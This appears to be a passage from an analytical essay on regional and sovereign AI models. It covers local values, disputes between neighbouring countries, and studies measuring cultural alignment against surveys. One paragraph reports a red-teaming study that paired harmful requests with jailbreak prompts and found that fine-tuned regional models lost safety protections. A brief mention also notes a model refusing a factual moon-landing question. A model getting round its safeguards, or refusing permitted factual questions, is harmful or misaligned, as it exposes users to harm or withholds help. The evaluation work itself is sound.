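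The Indian economist Amartya Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He argued that Asia has more than half the world's people and that they do not all share a single set of values. Its traditions include arguments for freedom as well as for obedience. The emperor Ashoka called for tolerance between religious sects in the third century BC, and Confucius did not recommend blind loyalty to the state. Western thinkers such as Plato also defended order and discipline. Sen disputed the claim that authoritarian rule brings faster growth, and argued that no country with a democratic government and a fairly free press had ever suffered a major famine.

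Sen's reply shows that a government cannot settle what its people value simply by announcing it, though it does not show that every country should have the same chatbot. Many Asians rejected their governments' account at the time. More than 100 non-governmental organisations from the region met in Bangkok in 1993 and issued their own declaration in support of universal rights. Later that year, 171 states agreed in Vienna that cultural differences mattered but that every state still had a duty to protect human rights.

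Local values can also be hard to identify. Britain introduced Singapore's ban on sex between men in 1938. After independence, Singapore's government kept the law and defended it as reflecting a conservative society, then repealed it in 2022. A model trained in 2007 to respect "Singaporean values" might have defended a colonial law that many Singaporeans opposed.

The case for local control is strongest on subjects such as manners, teaching and everyday family advice, where people can easily ignore or correct the model. It is weakest on questions about the government itself, because those in power would be choosing the answers about their own conduct. The UAE, for example, reportedly wants a chatbot that follows the monarchy's political line. A reasonable minimum is that no government may cite "local values" as grounds for making a regional model deny documented abuses or help persecute a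 minority.

### Conflicts between neighbours

A regional model's users may also be on opposite sides of a dispute. Some versions of SEA-LION cover both Thai and Khmer, and Thailand and Cambodia fought over their border in 2025. Religious rules can differ even where people speak almost the same language. Christians in Indonesia freely call God "Allah", while Malaysia has restricted Christians' use of the word for decades. EuroLLM covers both French and Turkish, but France recognised the Armenian genocide by law in 2001 and Turkey rejects the term.

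Giving each country its own version of events would please governments. But a Thai and a Cambodian student who asked the same model about the same war could then get incompatible accounts, with no sign that another existed, and the model their countries had jointly funded would make it harder for them to understand each other.

Alternatively, the model could describe the disagreement without taking a side. Asked about the Thai-Cambodian border, it could say that the International Court of Justice ruled in 1962 that the temple of Preah Vihear stands on Cambodian territory, and that the two governments still disagree about other areas. It could then set out each government's claims and the evidence for them. A good test is whether people on each side would recognise their own position in the answer, which developers could pay Thai and Cambodian reviewers to check.

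This approach has limits. South Korea objected to GPT-4's answer on Dokdo because it called the islets disputed, so some governments see even describing a dispute as taking a side. The developer also has to decide whose views to include, since people who live near a border may want something different from what either government wants. When the evidence strongly favors one account, treating both as equal would mislead the user. For example, most historians of the subject consider the killing of Armenians a genocide, and a good answer would say so as well as report Turkey's position.

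Huang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can make this distinction. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained why scientists believe it was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's list refused to answer. On political opinion questions, the public's model more often declined to take a position, so its answers matched those of every American political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. A regional model that describes disputes fairly could likewise score lower on any test that rewards agreement with survey answers.

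## Tests of whether regional models match local values

A model can write good Thai without knowing much about Thailand or giving answers that match Thai people's views, though sponsors of regional models often treat all three as one achievement. Complying with Thai law is also separate from sharing Thai people's views. For example, Thai law punishes insults to the king with up to 15 years in prison, so a model that refuses to criticise him is obeying the law. The refusal doesn't show what Thai people think, and the same law may stop them from telling an interviewer.

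| | Example | Has regional training improved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Writing natural Thai | Often, especially where the base model was weak |
| Cultural knowledge | Knowing how Thais mark the king's birthday | Sometimes, usually by a small amount |
| Agreement with local opinion | Giving the answers Thais give in surveys | Not shown against representative surveys |
| Obedience to local law | Refusing to insult the king | Yes in China, where developers train for it deliberately |

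A model built abroad can still obey a region's laws. Chinese regulators set exact targets for refusals, but a foreign company can also block illegal answers, as OpenAI plans to do in the UAE. The other three are harder for foreign developers to add, and researchers have tested them in several ways.

### Ten models and six countries

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden with two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They counted a model as sovereign if a domestic institution developed it with local data and presented it as an alternative to the dominant English-centred models.

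The researchers first gave every model between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages. The questions came mostly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions about each local model's own country, or about Norway for the Swedish model.

| Country | Local model | Local model's score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
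|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral 123B | 95.2 | 98.1 | 81.9 |
| China | Qwen2 72B | 85.3 | 81.7 | 45.9 |
| South Korea | HyperClova X | 71.7 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| South Korea | Exaone 3 7.8B | 44.8 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Thailand | Typhoon 8B | 45.8 | 72.7 | 47.1 |
| Norway | Nordic Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 95.1 | 62.4 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on questions about its own country, and that result should be treated with some caution because the questions came from C-Eval, a public exam that Alibaba uses to evaluate Qwen. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model got the same score as its 72-billion-parameter one, so both may have been trained on similar questions.

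Typhoon and the Nordic model give a better idea of what regional training adds, because their developers started from Llama 3 8B. Both scored below Llama, Typhoon by about three questions and the Nordic model by about one, even though Typhoon's developers had compiled the Thai exam. The Nordic model also did worse than Llama in other languages, scoring 83 per cent in English against Llama's 97, and 22 per cent in Thai against Llama's 47. Latam-GPT showed the same kind of forgetting.

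The Korean results are more encouraging. Exaone scored 7 points higher than Llama, and HyperClova X scored 14 points higher than the best foreign model apart from GPT-4o. Korean text and expertise probably helped the Korean models, but OpenAI's greater resources helped GPT-4o more. The exams also included some mathematics and science, which favours strong general models.

Next, 15 native speakers rated answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The questions concerned manners, taboos, traditions, food and social norms.

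| Language | Model | Fluency | Cultural fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | HyperClova X | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Korean | Exaone 3 7.8B | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Korean | Llama 3 8B | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Korean | GPT-4o | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Thai | Typhoon 8B | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Thai | Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Thai | GPT-4o | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Norwegian | Nordic Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Norwegian | Llama 3 8B | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Norwegian | GPT-4o | 5.0 | 5.0 |

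A model can be more fluent in a language without fitting the local culture better. Typhoon wrote much better Thai than Llama, but the raters thought its answers suited Thai norms slightly less well. In a second task, the models continued passages from well-known novels. On this task, HyperClova X scored higher than GPT-4o on cultural fit in Korean (4.7 against 4.3), and Mistral's larger model matched GPT-4o in French.

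Fifteen raters covered six languages, so each language had only two or three, and their agreement was fair to moderate. A half-point difference therefore means little. The models are also about two years old, so these scores are better evidence about the method of adapting a small model than about any product on sale now. The raters judged whether an answer suited local norms, which measures something closer to knowledge of etiquette than to opinion on contested subjects.

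Chae and colleagues' safety results are the most worrying part of their study. They wrote ten harmful requests, two each on crime, abuse, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They combined each request with 75 "jailbreak" prompts, texts designed to bypass a model's safety training, for a total of 750 attempts on each model. The attempts succeeded 15.6 per cent of the time on Llama 3 8B, and between 32.2 and 73.6 per cent of the time on models from companies with a mainly domestic market. They succeeded two to three times as often on Typhoon and the Nordic model as on Llama, so the developers of those two models had evidently weakened protections that Meta had built in.

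The researchers used only one family of attacks, and the models might rank differently under others. Still, after adapting a foreign model to its own language, a ministry should retest the model's refusals. Otherwise it may release a model that is more fluent but less safe than the original.

### How to score a model against a survey

Researchers usually test whether a model shares a population's opinions, which exams cannot show, by comparing its answers with responses to the World Values Survey. The survey's latest round includes interviews with over 1,000 people in each of 66 countries and territories.

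Suppose a survey asks whether men make better political leaders than women, and people and the model answer as follows. The last column is the difference between their running totals. After two options, for example, the totals are 80 per cent for people and 60 per cent for the model, a difference of 20 percentage points.

| Answer | People | Model | Gap in running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
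| Agree | 30% | 40% | 20 points |
| Disagree | 15% | 30% | 5 points |
| Strongly disagree | 5% | 10% | 0 points |

The gaps add up to a distance *d* of 0.55. This is how far, in steps along the scale, the average answer has to move to turn one set of answers into the other. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score is

1 − d / (N − 1) = 1 − 0.55 / 3 ≈ 0.82.

Researchers then average this over all the questions. A score of 1 means a perfect match. A score of 0.82 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a model would get here by always choosing "agree" or by spreading its answers evenly over all four options.

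### Chinese models and Chinese opinion

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, applied this score to eight models and 144 survey questions. They had each model write the percentage it would give each option. Three of the models were Chinese, which makes it possible to check whether a Chinese model matches Chinese opinion better than an American one does.

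| Match with Chinese answers | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Asked in Chinese to answer as a Chinese person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.863 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.817 | 0.850 | 0.883 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.795 | 0.847 | 0.873 |

GPT-5 came closest in all three conditions, though the differences are small. When asked in English, DeepSeek-R1 was a closer match for Americans (0.897) than for Chinese people. Earlier tests had found patterns of Chinese censorship in a model trained on R1's output. R1's developers had apparently trained it to avoid statements the Chinese state objects to, without making its answers match Chinese public opinion.

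DeepSeek and Alibaba sell worldwide and may never have tried to match Chinese survey answers. The comparison therefore shows that being made in China is not enough to make a model match those answers, but it doesn't test whether deliberate training could. Fanar's high cultural score doesn't resolve this, because the test was not based on a survey of Arab opinion.

### Re³Culture: people's values in concrete situations

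Survey questions are abstract, while people usually ask chatbots about something specific. In October 2026, a team led by Microsoft Research Asia published Re³Culture, a dataset that links these two kinds of question. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team recruited people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The abstract gives the number of participants as more than 700, and the detailed count is 924, including 342 in Singapore.

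All of them filled in two standard questionnaires. One, based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, measures ten broad values such as security, conformity and self-direction. The other measures the cultural dimensions proposed by Geert Hofstede, such as individualism. About 500 participants then took part in a longer exercise:

1. They chose a subject, such as respect for elders, and wrote three to five principles that people in their culture follow.
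2. They picked a question that they considered realistic, important and distinctive to their culture.
3. They ranked the values that should decide the answer, wrote an answer and listed responses to avoid.
4. They did this once for their community and once for themselves.

The result was 6,402 sets of answers to concrete questions. One question was whether a person should avoid the spotlight. A Singaporean participant ranked modesty first when answering for the community, but put rewarding competence first and left modesty out when answering for themselves. A model trained to give the "Singaporean" answer could therefore contradict the personal views of the participant who supplied it.

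Yao and colleagues used the questionnaires to predict how the same people would rank values in concrete situations. If someone ranked security above self-direction in the questionnaire, for example, the prediction was that security would also come first when the two competed in a real question. Such predictions were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and rights, but self-direction was about three times as important as conformity in questions about personal life choices. So a model that matches a country's general values could still give its people advice they would reject. The true link may be somewhat stronger than 53 per cent suggests, because GPT-5.4 sorted participants' value labels into Schwartz's ten categories, and any mistakes would have weakened the measured link.

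The team also compared the questionnaire and situated answers with those of nine general models from the GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, and five regional models: LLM-jp and Swallow from Japan, EXAONE and A.X from South Korea, and SEA-LION v4.5. The comparison also included versions of Qwen that the team had trained on existing cultural datasets.

Telling a model which culture to represent improved the match with the Schwartz questionnaire in all three groups. But a substantial gap remained, and random samples of a country's own people matched that country much better. These results show that regional development has not closed the gap, but they don't settle whether SEA-LION represents Singaporeans better than GPT or Kimi does. Two of the five regional models also build on foreign ones, Swallow on OpenAI's gpt-oss and SEA-LION on Qwen.

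When models played members of a culture, their answers were usually closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what participants believed themselves. They also matched people aged 18 to 44 better than older people, and Singapore's three largest ethnic groups better than smaller ones such as Eurasians. Role-play improved the general models' scores on the Hofstede questionnaire, but it did not consistently help them choose the values people chose in specific situations.

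Re³Culture probably exaggerates how much cultures differ in everyday use, because a filter kept only questions on which models playing different cultures disagreed, and participants then had to rate a question as culturally distinctive before answering it. Reviewers also sent work back if more than 80 per cent of a participant's personal answers closely resembled their community answers, so participants who really did agree with their community would have had trouble passing.

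### Telling a global model where its user lives

A regional model has to do better than a global model with a good prompt, since a prompt costs almost nothing. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries. The table shows how far each prompt moved a model's answers towards those of local people, from a starting distance of 0.31 to 0.37. Negative numbers mean the answers moved away.

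| Model | Local language only | "The user is from this country" | "Answer as a person from this country" | "Predict a local person's answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, it removed about a fifth of the distance. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable because each model gave only one answer, which can't match the range of answers in a population. In the example about political leaders, even the best single answer leaves a distance of 0.25.

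The prompts helped most on religion, gender roles and work. They helped little on trust in institutions and democracy, the topics where a government is most likely to want a say. A model that can predict what Egyptians think also won't necessarily give an Egyptian advice that reflects it. A ministry could tell a model to predict local opinion and base its answers on it, but each answer would repeat any stereotypes behind the prediction.

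When Wedgwood and colleagues changed only the language, the match improved only for Gemini, and only slightly. Liu, Kaneko and Chu, however, found that switching from English to the local language improved the match in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. The two teams measured different things. Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked for percentages and compared them with one country's answers. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with those of everyone interviewed in that language, so Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans counted as one group. It is therefore not safe to assume that a model will express local views just because people write to it in their own language.

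An Arabic test gives further reason for doubt. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) tested JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer option and never writes text. The researchers asked it Hofstede's 24 questions in English and Arabic, sometimes describing a Saudi or an American respondent and sometimes describing no respondent. They collected 288,000 answers across eight ways of asking the questions.

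When no respondent was described, JEV's answers were closer to those it gave for Americans than to those it gave for Saudis, even in Arabic. Changing the respondent from American to Saudi moved the answers in the direction of the published difference between the two countries, 87 per cent of the way in English but only 62 per cent in Arabic. The answers also moved in wrong directions, for example by making Saudis less focused on the long term than Americans, when Hofstede's figures show Saudis as slightly more focused on it.

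JEV learned mainly from English, so its results are not evidence about Jais or ALLaM. But Chae and colleagues cite earlier research in which even models trained only on Arabic text showed Western biases.

### When cultural training removes disagreement

Developers can also train a model directly on survey answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, did this with six small models, using answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then gave the models details of other respondents, such as country, age, sex and education, and had the models predict those respondents' answers.

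Training raised every model's match with real respondents by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. It also reduced diversity, measured as the average difference between answers given for people from different countries. Real people scored 37.9 on this measure, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. One version of Google's Gemma 2 fell to 0.5, which means it gave almost the same answers for people from every country.

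Simple arithmetic shows why a better match can hide this. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A and 40 per cent choose B, and the model can't tell from a description who chooses which. If it answers A every time, it is right for 60 per cent of people. If it answers in the same proportions as the population, it is right for only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent.

Training that rewards correct predictions therefore pushes a model towards the majority answer. The earlier experiments on American survey questions found the same tendency.

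On questions with a scale, the trained models sometimes gave a middle answer that was close to most people's but was not the most popular. Asked how far they trusted people of another nationality, 54 per cent of people said "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. For one type of Nigerian respondent, training made the match worse, with one Qwen model's score falling from 51.5 to 37.6.

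Zhang, Xu and Zhang used only supervised fine-tuning on about 280 people's answers, so the effect might be weaker with more data or other training methods. But their models had to represent 14 countries at once, which is closer to the task of a regional model than a national one. If AI Singapore trained SEA-LION this way to match Southeast Asian opinion, the model could score better on average while giving Vietnamese and Filipinos the same answer.

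### Why survey scores can mislead

The first problem is that models may not answer questionnaires the way people do. Questionnaires often include pairs of opposite statements, so a person who agrees with one should disagree with the other. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 56 models that did not follow this pattern. People's answers to opposite statements were strongly negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), while the models' answers were positively correlated (0.61 to 0.81), meaning that models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Such a model may appear religious, secular or both, depending on how the questions are worded.

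Forced choices add another distortion. A model that would normally set out both sides has to pick one, and some models favour a particular letter or position regardless of the option's content. Didenko and colleagues' own test, for example, asks models to choose between two reasonable actions in 224 situations. In 129 of the 141 situations where they could classify the options automatically, the answer that raised a model's score came second. The order stayed the same throughout the main test, so a model that tended to choose the second option would score higher for no cultural reason. The researchers found no large order effect in a pilot, but they kept too few details of it to rule out a small one.

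In Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79 per cent of the prediction questions, compared with 97 per cent for GPT-5.4. If a model refuses to answer the most sensitive questions, its score covers only the easier ones.

A model's score on a values questionnaire may not predict its behaviour, even if the score is stable. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which models' questionnaire answers had almost no correlation (0.04) with what they wrote about concrete situations, and another in which models' stated values were only weakly related to their choices in a donation task. Project Tapestry's researchers found a similar gap between stated values and behaviour.

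Ratings of real conversations do not reliably show whether a model matches local values. Yao and colleagues examined feedback from an earlier dataset in which people chose between models' answers on moral and controversial subjects. People gave agreement with their values as a reason in only 11 per cent of the feedback, and mentioned helpfulness in 56 per cent. A regional model could therefore get higher ratings by writing clearer Thai, even if it matched local values no better than its rivals.

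The survey data that models are compared with have weaknesses too. The latest round of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022, and its interviewers visited Myanmar in 2020, a year before the military coup. A model that matched those answers exactly could be badly wrong about what people there now think of the army. Hofstede's national scores combine answers from different respondents, periods and versions of the questionnaire. Asseri and Asseri point out that each score includes a constant that researchers choose and have not published for the two countries, so nobody can calculate exactly how far a model is from the Saudi score. In countries that punish dissent, people may also hide their political views from interviewers.

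In Re³Culture, groups within a country, such as young and old or men and women, differed by an average of 0.31 points on the Schwartz questionnaire, almost as much as whole countries differed from each other (0.35). A model that perfectly matched the Japanese average could therefore be almost as far from elderly Japanese people as Japan is from South Korea.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than individual scores. Didenko and colleagues gave their questions to 20 models, including several from Russia, and varied the topic and the model's role. They also asked 11 of the models in Russian and changed how randomly they answered. Scores sometimes moved by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order.

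The fairest test of regional training is to compare a model with its base model on the same questions. AI Singapore could do this for SEA-LION v4.5 and the Qwen model it was built on, using the concrete questions that Singaporeans answered for Re³Culture. AI Singapore would also need new participants in Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand and the Philippines, because Singaporeans' answers can't represent the views of the other people SEA-LION is meant to serve.
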